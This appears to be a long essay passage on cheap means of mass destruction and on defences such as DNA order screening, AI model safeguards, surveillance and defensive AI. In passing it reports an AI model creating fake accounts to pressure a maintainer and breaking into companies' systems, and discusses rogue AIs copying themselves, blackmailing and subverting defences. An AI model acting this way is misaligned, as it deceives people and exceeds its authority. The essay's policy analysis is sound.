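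The strongest models can do more than exploit known weaknesses. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first OpenAI model to reach that level (OpenAI, 2026). A few years ago, only the best-funded teams could do this kind of work.

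Cyberattacks best fit the "cheap" part of the premise, but they are far less deadly than a pandemic. They kill people only indirectly, when a hospital, water supply or power grid stops working for long enough, and in the meantime staff can switch to manual operation, restore data from copies or move patients elsewhere. The damage is usually reversible. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* cites the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover as an example of severe and prolonged disruption, but the company recovered.

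One successful cyberattack can spread very widely, though. In May 2017 a self-copying program called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. It spread faster than any disease could, but a security researcher found a way to halt it within hours, and a repair for the flaw it used was already available. Once somebody has written a repair, every computer can have a copy, whereas a new vaccine has to be manufactured and injected. AI also helps developers repair flaws faster. Horne said the developers of Linux, the software behind much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

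An attack that physically damages essential services is the hardest case for this view. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the energy sector still uses old systems that weren't designed to be connected to the internet. If an attack destroyed large electrical equipment across a country, replacing it could take many months, and a long winter blackout could kill a great many people. To kill millions of people, an attacker would probably have to keep several essential services down across a large area while engineers tried to restore them. That is closer to a war than to a single act, and states are better placed to do it than individuals.

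### Nuclear material

For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is still the fissile material. Making it takes large plants, specialised equipment and a lot of time, and foreign intelligence agencies are usually watching. Much of the science has been public for decades, so better explanations from an AI model would not remove this obstacle. An individual would have to steal or buy the material. AI might help a little with planning that, but states would still guard the stocks.

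A single bomb can also do only limited damage, because a blast doesn't replicate itself as a pathogen does. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945. A crude bomb in a more crowded city might kill several times as many, which would still usually fall short of a catastrophe. But if a government blamed the wrong country and retaliated, one bomb could lead to millions of deaths, most of them from the states' own weapons.

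Nuclear weapons are deadly but not cheap. Someone could still find a much cheaper way to make the material for them, which is the sort of discovery Nielsen worries about.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria.

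Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium until the infection was severe. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either. The scientists thought it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it. It would not need to pass directly from person to person. It is uncertain whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food. It could not digest many ordinary nutrients, but it could use those that have no mirror form as well as ordinary bacteria do.

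No one can make a mirror bacterium yet. According to the 2024 warning, making one would take at least another decade, large investments and several technical advances. That estimate came before AI agents began to do much scientific work, so it may now be too long. But there is little sign that AI has made the danger easier to see. When the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked trained biologists who did not know about mirror bacteria to predict their effects, those who used AI did slightly worse than those who did not, partly because the AI misled them.

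The cost might also fall suddenly. Building the first mirror bacterium would be expensive, but bacteria reproduce, so anyone who obtained a living sample could have more for almost nothing. A well-funded laboratory could therefore make a means of destruction cheap without intending any harm.

### Catastrophe and extinction

All of these figures concern death tolls far below extinction. A disease that killed one person in a thousand would be a catastrophe, with about eight million deaths. Even if a disease killed 99.99 per cent of people, around 800,000 would survive.

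RAND's 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate. In its assessment, nuclear war was very unlikely to kill everyone. Even if an AI set off all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions and fallout would not reach everyone because people live in too many places, and some would probably survive the cold and famine that followed. An extremely lethal engineered disease was a more plausible cause of extinction, although isolated people might survive it. To make the climate unlivable, an AI would have to produce enormous quantities of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, which would take a lot of industrial capacity and a long time.

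RAND could not rule out human extinction, but thought it would be immensely hard to cause and that people would usually have time to respond. One of its scientists writes in Scientific American that he finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom. A lone attacker with cheap equipment lacks the industrial capacity and endurance that RAND's scenarios require, so the study is stronger evidence against extinction by such a person than by a dominant AI.

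The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century at 1 in 30. His reasoning overlaps with the cheap-means argument, since he expects that as biology gets easier, thousands or millions of times more people will be able to use it. Thorstad is sceptical about biological extinction in particular, and argues in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) that Ord's evidence is far too weak to support such a high figure. More people with the ability would mean more attempts, but it wouldn't make any one attempt able to reach everyone on Earth.

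Biorisk experts and forecasters with strong records also disagree sharply about how likely engineered pathogens are to cause human extinction by 2100. In a 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate was 1 per cent and the forecasters' was 0.01 per cent, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. Thorstad has cited the lower figure, but the experts' estimate rose during the tournament. The experts also thought biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths less likely than the forecasters did. This is an odd combination of views, which suggests that neither group based its numbers on a detailed model.

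The sceptics are probably right that a cheap biological attack is very unlikely to cause extinction, at least with anything that exists today. Their arguments give much less reason to rule out millions of deaths, since Covid-19 killed that many while leaving more than 99 per cent of people alive.

### Whether anything is both cheap and deadly

| Means | What mainly stops an individual | Effect of AI so far | What one success could do |
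|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Repairs, backups and manual operation | Large | Disrupt many countries, probably with few deaths |
| Nuclear weapon | Fissile material | Slight | Kill tens or hundreds of thousands in one city |
| Engineered disease | Laboratory skill and judgement | Large on paper, modest in the laboratory | Possibly kill millions |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody can make them yet | Unclear | Possibly devastate people, animals and plants |

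Cyberattack is the only one of the four means that is already cheap for very many people, and it is the least deadly. If "cheap" includes having the skill to use it, no means is yet clearly both cheap and able to kill millions. Backups make a cyberattack less deadly, and vaccines and clean air could do the same for a disease.

An engineered disease comes closest to satisfying the first premise, because many people could already afford the work and AI is good at reducing the kind of obstacle that remains. The premise may be nearly true today for a skilled virologist with a laboratory, but there are few such people and they rarely want to kill anyone. For an untrained person, it was still false with the models of 2025. Nobody has shown that it remains false with the models of 2026, and repeating the Active Site trial would be the most direct way to find out.

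## Keeping the means out of reach

Many people could already afford the work of engineering a disease, but they would also need the genetic material and perhaps an AI model's help. Whoever controls either can refuse to provide it. Such defences reduce N, the number of agents able to use a means of mass destruction.

How much restricting access helps depends on who loses it. A barrier that stops only actors who would probably have failed anyway could greatly lower N but hardly change the risk.

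### Fissile material

The oldest controls of this kind restrict access to plutonium and highly enriched uranium. States hold nearly all of the world's stock, and international inspectors check that no one diverts any from civilian plants. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation for the small number of states with nuclear weapons.

The barrier would weaken if enrichment became easy. Bostrom would therefore discourage research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, because any technique that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes a secret programme more feasible. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that. He thinks the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder and more expensive.

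Controlling fissile material works because nuclear bombs require it and few people need it for anything else. The same approach fails in the "easy nukes" story, where a bomb can be made from glass, metal and batteries, which are everywhere before anyone knows they are dangerous. Synthetic DNA falls in between. It could help someone make a dangerous virus, but thousands of laboratories need it for harmless work, so suppliers have to pick out the dangerous orders rather than refuse everyone.

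### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories usually buy synthetic DNA online from specialist companies. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes how a careful supplier handles an order. The supplier compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away.

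The need to screen DNA orders has long been obvious. In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA to a private address, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* recounts. The larger DNA synthesis companies responded to worries like this by forming the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary group whose members follow a common screening procedure.

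In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested screening by ordering fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 companies. Thirty-six supplied them, including 12 members of the consortium (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The consortium called the study misleading. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose laboratory ran the test, thinks such orders should be exceedingly hard to place (Esvelt, *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments to recreate the 1918 flu virus*).

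Screening is meant to stop an attacker before their skill matters, and in this test it stopped two of the 38 orders. The test doesn't show that a random buyer was close to starting a pandemic, because the buyer would still have to turn the fragments into a virus, and the novices in the Active Site trial mostly failed at that kind of work.

Many suppliers may not screen at all. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. They think the main reason in many poorer countries is that governments haven't considered screening, not that anyone opposes it.

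Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, has set targets for 2030. It wants more than 80 per cent of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to make it hard for malicious buyers to tell which suppliers are lax, while keeping DNA cheap and easy for honest customers to get (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

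Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and 90 per cent of those recognise a dangerous one. Then 72 per cent of all suppliers would stop it. A buyer who picks one supplier at random has a 28 per cent chance of success, and a buyer who tries five has an 81 per cent chance of finding one that will ship. But if the first refusal leads to an arrest, the chance stays at 28 per cent however many suppliers the buyer planned to try. Reporting refused orders may therefore matter as much as refusing them.

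AI is making the screening harder. Gammack warns that databases of known threats become less reliable once AI can redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles the ones listed. Monrad and colleagues say that many current screening procedures may be inadequate against AI agents unless they are patched further. They are optimistic about the patches, but admit that screening could one day become less robust than they had hoped.

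An AI agent trying to buy synthetic DNA would have to pass the same checks as a person, and it might be good at passing them. Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, so a supplier can't assume that a customer with a plausible name and email address is real.

### The law in late 2026

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the national screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of the sequence), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test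 whether suppliers meet them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes effect in stages and won't apply in full until October 2027.

The policy replaces a 2024 framework that also relied on federal funding but largely left suppliers to vouch for themselves. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, the bioengineer Drew Endy calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he isn't sure that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt also welcomes the policy but points out that it doesn't cover short sequences. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall has doubts too, noting that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

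The biggest gap is work done without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has none. The person of most concern here, someone working alone with a grudge, is even less likely to have a federal grant. Suppliers that sell to customers with and without federal funding may decide to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but they don't have to.

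Congress could close this gap. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies generally to screen orders and customers (National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026)). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening (ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*). Unusually, the gene synthesis companies that would have to obey such a law also want it. Gammack, who runs one, says that under voluntary rules a firm that skips screening may win the order.

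The European Union's proposed Biotech Act is stricter. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect it to be adopted in 2027, though in June 2026 the Parliament and the Council had not yet formally scrutinised the main proposal (Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*). Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. As of December 2026, no general law in the United States, the EU or Britain requires every supplier to screen.

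American rules could still affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases. Foreign suppliers that want those customers would have to comply, so they think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. BGI, a large Chinese supplier, has already joined the consortium. The risk from the other half would remain. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are in China and warns that buyers could turn to more permissive countries.

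### Synthesis as a service

More drastically, Bostrom proposes that governments let only a few closely monitored providers own DNA synthesis machines and sell synthesis as a service. Inspectors could then check ten companies thoroughly instead of 700 superficially, and a buyer turned away by one would have few others to try.

The market has moved in the opposite direction, toward benchtop machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA out of sight of any supplier. The new American policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This makes a benchtop machine work rather like a branch of Bostrom's monitored service. But the rule covers new machines, and Gronvall worries about the many already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but doesn't require it. Monrad and colleagues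 say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

A service with few providers would have drawbacks that Bostrom doesn't discuss. The providers could charge more, and each would hold many customers' confidential designs. Mehta and Hopkins see a milder version of the problem in ordinary screening rules, which favour big companies because they can more easily afford to comply. They suggest that public standards and independent screening firms would help smaller suppliers compete.

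Bostrom also suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories and licences for amateur biologists. These would help most in the first years after a dangerous discovery, when perhaps only a few hundred specialists could use it and keeping one unstable person out of that group could noticeably reduce the risk. Once the technique was easy enough for millions of people, checking laboratory staff would help very little.

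### Giving up a technology

Access to a dangerous technology is hard to control, but Bostrom thinks that avoiding the development of such technologies is hopeless as a general policy. Nobody knows in advance which inventions are dangerous, so avoiding all of them would mean stopping almost all invention everywhere. He doesn't think that is realistic, and he would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. People who care less than Bostrom about humanity's distant future may not accept the point about stagnation, but the policy's impracticality is enough reason to reject it.

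He does support giving up particular lines of research, such as laser enrichment and biological weapons. More generally, he proposes slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. This makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order of invention still matters. For example, the world is much safer if people learn to detect new diseases quickly before amateurs can engineer them.

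The principle can be applied only if people have some warning of what a line of research will lead to. Scientists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone could make them, which is encouraging, but Szilard's position in the "easy nukes" story is discouraging. Bostrom also says that giving defenders a head start can't solve the problem if protection will always be much harder than destruction.

In July 2026 the US government adopted a form of narrow relinquishment by banning federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes work likely to make a biological agent more harmful or transmissible with serious consequences for society. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, institutions that receive federal money must check all their proposed and current life sciences research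 against the new criteria, including projects nobody had thought risky. They must also train researchers every year and accept much closer scrutiny of work with foreign partners. The ban applies only to federal funding, so a privately funded laboratory could in principle do the same experiments.

### Safeguards on AI models

Like DNA suppliers, AI companies sell something useful to millions of people that could also help a few to kill. The simplest safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals deter casual users, but Gray Swan found that they become less reliable when users keep trying to get around them.

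Anthropic therefore adds classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous content even if the main model has agreed to help. Amodei puts their cost at close to 5 per cent of the total cost of running some models. That is a small price for protection against a pandemic, but a competitor could save money by going without classifiers, and Amodei worries that companies will drop theirs for this reason. Gammack describes the same problem among DNA suppliers.

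A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, doubling its failure rate. But the previous version had scored only 33 per cent, so general progress had added far more hacking ability than the removal took away.

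That is perhaps unsurprising, since hacking is largely a matter of understanding software, and nobody would remove that understanding from a model meant to write code. Removal might work better for specialised facts about pathogens, which a model can't so easily work out from its other knowledge, but the result for hacking doesn't settle whether it would. Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best, because people can rediscover what someone has hidden. The same applies to data removal, since a capable enough AI system could presumably rediscover what was removed.

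Developers can also give different people different versions of a model. In April 2026 Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. In November it released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, and their applications resemble the checks that DNA suppliers run on customers. This lets defenders use abilities that Anthropic doesn't want to give to everyone. The approach depends on good checks and on nobody stealing the model.

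Restricting who can use a model protects against malicious users, but not against the model itself. When Mythos 5 broke into real companies' systems, it was working for Anthropic's own testers. The barriers that matter against a misaligned agent are those outside the AI company, such as the DNA supplier's.

None of these safeguards is secure on an open-weight model, because people who download the model can remove them. Before releasing such a model, developers have to decide whether it would be safe without any safeguards, and they can't recall it if they are wrong.

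### How long a lead lasts

Even if no company ever published a model, others would eventually be able to build their own. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyse how this happens. They write the performance a developer can reach as

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the money spent on computing, *f*ₕ converts money into computation, and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions improve over time. This has two effects. More people can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and any given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

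Suppose a dangerous capability appears at a certain level of performance. A company with an enormous budget reaches that level first. Ordinary companies can afford to reach it later, and individuals later still, but by then the leader has moved on to something better. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy, for example, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

According to the paper's figures, the price of a given amount of computation halved about every two years, and the computation needed for a given result in image recognition halved about every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of achieving that result roughly every six and a half months, which fits the fall from $1,000 to $5. At that rate, a capability that first cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after about three and a half years, and $10,000 after a little over seven.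 These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because language models may not follow the same curve.

Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors. In that time, governments can learn what dangers to expect, restrict laboratory equipment and dangerous materials, and pay the leading companies to build defences with their more capable models. This works only if those companies test their models properly and tell governments what they find.

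The critical period can be much shorter than falling costs suggest. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, everyone gets the capability at once, and a thief may get it almost as quickly. For cyberattacks, the period may already be only months. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored high on one hacking test. That score doesn't show that the two models are equally dangerous.

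Some dangerous models may need little computation from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3. Governments that watch only the largest training runs could therefore miss a specialised biological model. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that a better model always helps the defender. Even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for something that a somewhat weaker one had designed. They think governments may have to limit the spread of a capability in such areas before it becomes cheap.

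### Keeping control or buying time

People who work on these barriers disagree about how long they can last. The best argument for lasting control is that nuclear weapons have stayed out of private hands for more than eighty years. Monrad and colleagues have similar hopes for DNA and think better screening can bring "unprecedented security" to its supply.

Others are more pessimistic. Bostrom thinks limiting access helps against some threats but is useless against others, especially those whose ingredients are already everywhere. Pilz and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully control the spread of AI capabilities, even with global coordination and strict oversight of computing. Nielsen goes further and expects that someone will always build an AI system without the restraints.

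Much of the disagreement depends on which means are scarce. Fissile material is still scarce because making it takes a large plant. An AI model is a file that can be copied for almost nothing, so one leak can permanently end control over it. Synthetic DNA used to be harder to get, but it is becoming easier to make as benchtop synthesis machines spread. Controls on fissile material can probably last for decades, while the main effect of limits on AI models is probably to delay access. Whether DNA can be kept out of reach probably depends on whether governments deal with benchtop machines while there are still few of them.

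Delay is still useful. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an attack in each year that a capability is widely available, a five-year delay avoids a risk of about 5 per cent, even if nobody uses those years to prepare. Preparing during the delay may also lower the risk afterwards.

Restrictions burden honest people for as long as they last. Esvelt expects the new screening policy to give biosafety officers much more work. A classifier may block a biologist's ordinary question about a virus, and a small hospital may not qualify for the model that would best find the security flaws in its software. Closed models are also harder for outsiders to examine. Pilz and colleagues accept that publishing parameters helps independent researchers, and would give responsible ones controlled access instead. But at present, the company whose model the researchers want to criticise usually decides who counts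 as responsible.

These drawbacks are easier to justify for some restrictions than for others. Screening DNA orders delays a small number of customers and leaves everyone free to publish and to do almost any experiment. Withholding a general-purpose AI model affects millions of people, nearly all of them harmless, and may delay its spread by only a few months.

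## Stopping a lone attacker and limiting the damage

Some attackers will get past DNA suppliers and the safeguards on AI models. Someone then has to catch them before they act, or the world has to be able to withstand the attack.

### Why the threat of punishment isn't enough

States discourage most serious crime by threatening to punish it. The threat works on people who fear the punishment and think they will probably be caught, but Bostrom considers the apocalyptic residual undeterrable. His guess of more than one person in a million already excludes anyone prison would deter, so longer sentences would hardly reduce the number.

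Other attackers may expect to remain unknown. The FBI caught Theodore Kaczynski only after his brother recognised his writing. The maker of a disease could be even harder to identify. Experts still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, so someone who released a virus might hope people would think the outbreak was natural.

Punishing software makes even less sense. A company can delete an AI agent, but the agent may not care, and other instances of the same model will keep running. The law can threaten the people around the agent instead. In *d/acc*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) discusses making users, developers and companies that offer AI as a service liable for the harm it does. He also suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe, which would give every company a reason to secure its machines. He admits that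 some users will be anonymous or have no money. No company could pay for millions of deaths either, but liability could still make people more careful, which would do much more to prevent accidents than to stop someone who wants to kill.

### Finding the attacker beforehand

Ordinary police and intelligence work relies on people noticing preparations. A plotter may have to recruit helpers or buy unusual equipment, and either can alarm a friend or a supplier. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, compares this protection to the urban theorist Jane Jacobs's "eyes on the street", the safety that comes from having many different people around who will notice trouble and step in. It is far from perfect, since Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members and still carried out several attacks before the police stopped it. Someone who works alone with an AI system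 needs no recruits, so fewer people can notice.

AI could also give the authorities less time to discover a plot. Suppose they have a 5 per cent chance of discovering it in each week of preparation. Over twenty weeks, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding it. If AI shortens the preparation to four weeks, their chance drops to 19 per cent.

Bostrom thinks that if a technology were as dangerous as "easy nukes", states would need to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Whether that is feasible depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from things people should be free to do. He finds it plausible that a state making full use of today's technology could deal with a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities.

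In his extreme case, the "high-tech panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, the software alerts a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuses.

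The price of the technology for watching everyone on Earth might fall to about $140 per person per year. Bostrom calculates that at that price, the surveillance would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, it comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He adds that the system might save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

That price doesn't include the harm from false alarms. Suppose one person in a million is preparing an attack, or 8,000 people worldwide. A system that spots 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand will flag about 7,900 plotters and eight million innocent people, roughly a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom expects that if "easy nukes" had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio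 would require a system that wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000. Officers could clear many of the innocent people by investigating further, but the system would still have missed 80 plotters.

Bostrom's argument about timing is harder to answer. Building a reliable system would take many years, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction the next week. States might therefore have to build the system in advance and keep it on standby. They would also need a way to make every country take part, because a single state that refused could shelter someone able to start a pandemic that kills billions.

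Bostrom accepts that a dictator could use a surveillance system that was already built and on standby. One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to approve its use, and to show each official only the information needed for a decision. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times could reduce the risk of tyranny if it prevented a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis. He says there are weighty arguments on both sides, and he doesn't conclude that the world should build such a system. He says he is only adding a reason that people had overlooked.

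### Objections to watching everyone

Bostrom himself raises some of the objections. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down people who live differently. People who know that everything they say is recorded may stop saying anything daring. People with a terrible ideology could also come to control a world government with this power, and no other country would be left to show a better way.

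Buterin objects that the central authority is often the source of the danger. He notes that Covid-19 may have come from research that several governments funded, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Buterin (2025), *My response to AI 2027*, adds that a powerful AI could subvert a centralised defence and use it to attack. An AI in control of the panopticon would know where everybody was and what they were doing. Amodei thinks people should probably worry substantially more about somebody using AI to seize or hold power than about lone attackers. One method he fears is mass surveillance, in which a government could use AI to read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it.

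The panopticon also relies on tags worn by people, so it would not directly monitor an AI agent in a data centre. The cameras would record what a person typed to an AI system, which could expose someone asking for help with a weapon. But an agent acting on its own might go undetected until it needed a human to do something physical. Catching it earlier would require monitoring the computers too.

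Monitoring helps only if the people doing it understand what they see. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century military leader visiting the Manhattan Project. The leader could tell from its secrecy and scale that it was important, but could not work out its purpose from nineteenth-century physics. In the Second World War, German commanders knew about Britain's radar stations but did not realise how much British air defence depended on them, so they put too little effort into destroying them. Nielsen expects this problem to be much worse with superhuman AI. Safety will depend on whether defenders understand more than attackers and learn faster.

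Nielsen nevertheless wants researchers to explore what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", which would be strong enough to prevent catastrophes while protecting liberal values. It would build on older limits on state power, such as search warrants and the separation of powers, and give institutions reasons to check on each other. Cryptography could help, since some methods let a computer analyse data without revealing it. Many people tell him that this much surveillance always leads to totalitarianism. He thinks that reaction helps to prevent abuses but has also discouraged people from looking for a better design, though he hasn't shown that one exists.

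Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post objects more generally that very unlikely disasters may make bad policy, just as lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law. For every extreme scenario that would justify more government, there may be another that would justify less, and it is hard to weigh them. Existing institutions also seem to handle such scenarios badly, Hanson argues, citing policymakers' response to fears about nanotechnology. Bostrom said almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance because they were already well known, but Hanson thinks anyone looking for new benefits should also look for new drawbacks.

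For now these objections seem stronger than the case for the panopticon. No means of mass destruction is yet clearly both cheap and able to kill millions, while the danger from oppressive governments is well documented. The balance would change if somebody discovered an easy way to destroy a city, and Bostrom is right that it might then be too late to start building the panopticon.

### Good AI against bad AI

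A less intrusive idea is to use AI systems for defense. Optimists expect most AI systems to behave well and, together, to outmatch the few that don't. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) describes "defensive AI" as agents that work alongside other agents, look for misuse and act fast enough to stop harm from spreading. Banks already use simpler software that flags fraudulent payments within milliseconds. But banks can afford to lose some money to fraud, while a single failure to stop a biological attack might kill millions of people.

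Buterin makes a better argument for optimism in his response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He objects that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, he argues, the second strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

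This is a fair criticism of any story in which only the attacker improves, but people would have to let the second-strongest AI defend them. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) doubts that they would. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Byrnes argues that powerful good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios, because attacking may be easier than defending, the defenders may lack resources, and humans may not trust them enough. Better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society probably wouldn't solve this. Byrnes considers only drastic solutions feasible, and thinks even these are unlikely to happen. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building an AGI, rely on friendly AGIs that humans can't correct, or build an enormous defence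 system after an AGI has already caused a disaster.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025) explains how the law would hold defenders back. A well-behaved AI acts for people who can be sued or prosecuted, while a rogue AI can steal money, blackmail people and copy itself onto other people's computers. A security company's AI could protect its clients' systems but do little elsewhere. A police AI would have to wait until someone broke the law, and could act only in its own country. A military AI could act abroad but would risk starting a war. Defenders would have some advantages, such as the authorities' cooperation and legal access to money and staff, but these may not be enough.

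Governments could give defensive AI more freedom, but the incidents of 2026 are a good reason to hesitate. An AI allowed to break into suspected attackers' computers would be doing much the same thing Mythos 5 did to strangers, and it could misjudge its targets just as badly.

The main worry in the essay is that an attacker may have to succeed in only one domain. Suppose defenders stop 99 per cent of attacks in each of four domains, but only 70 per cent of biological attacks. An attacker who tries once in each of the five domains has a 33 per cent chance of succeeding somewhere. If the other four defences became perfect, the chance would still be 30 per cent. The essay rates biology as strongly favouring attackers at present, but it describes its ratings as speculative and concludes that the overall balance between attack and defence remains uncertain.

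A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* suggests that the world could perhaps tolerate weaker misaligned AI systems as long as the most powerful ones are aligned. That may be true of attempts to take over the world, which stronger systems would have time to resist. The argument is less reassuring if a weak system can obtain a weapon that could kill millions of people before the stronger ones react.

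### The offence-defence balance

How far defensive AI can help also depends on the technology. The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing or containing that harm. The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* defines it as a ratio of costs:

balance = cost of a successful attack ÷ cost of defending against it

If attacking costs three times as much as defending, the balance is 3, which favours the defender. A balance below 1 favours the attacker.

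For defence against a lone attacker, whether the world can afford something that works matters more than whether it costs less than the attack, because the rest of the world has far more money than the attacker. If an engineered disease cost $50,000 to make and adequate defences cost $50 billion, the ratio of attack cost to defence cost would be one in a million. That ratio alone makes defence look hopeless, but societies already pay for fire protection, which costs vastly more than a box of matches.

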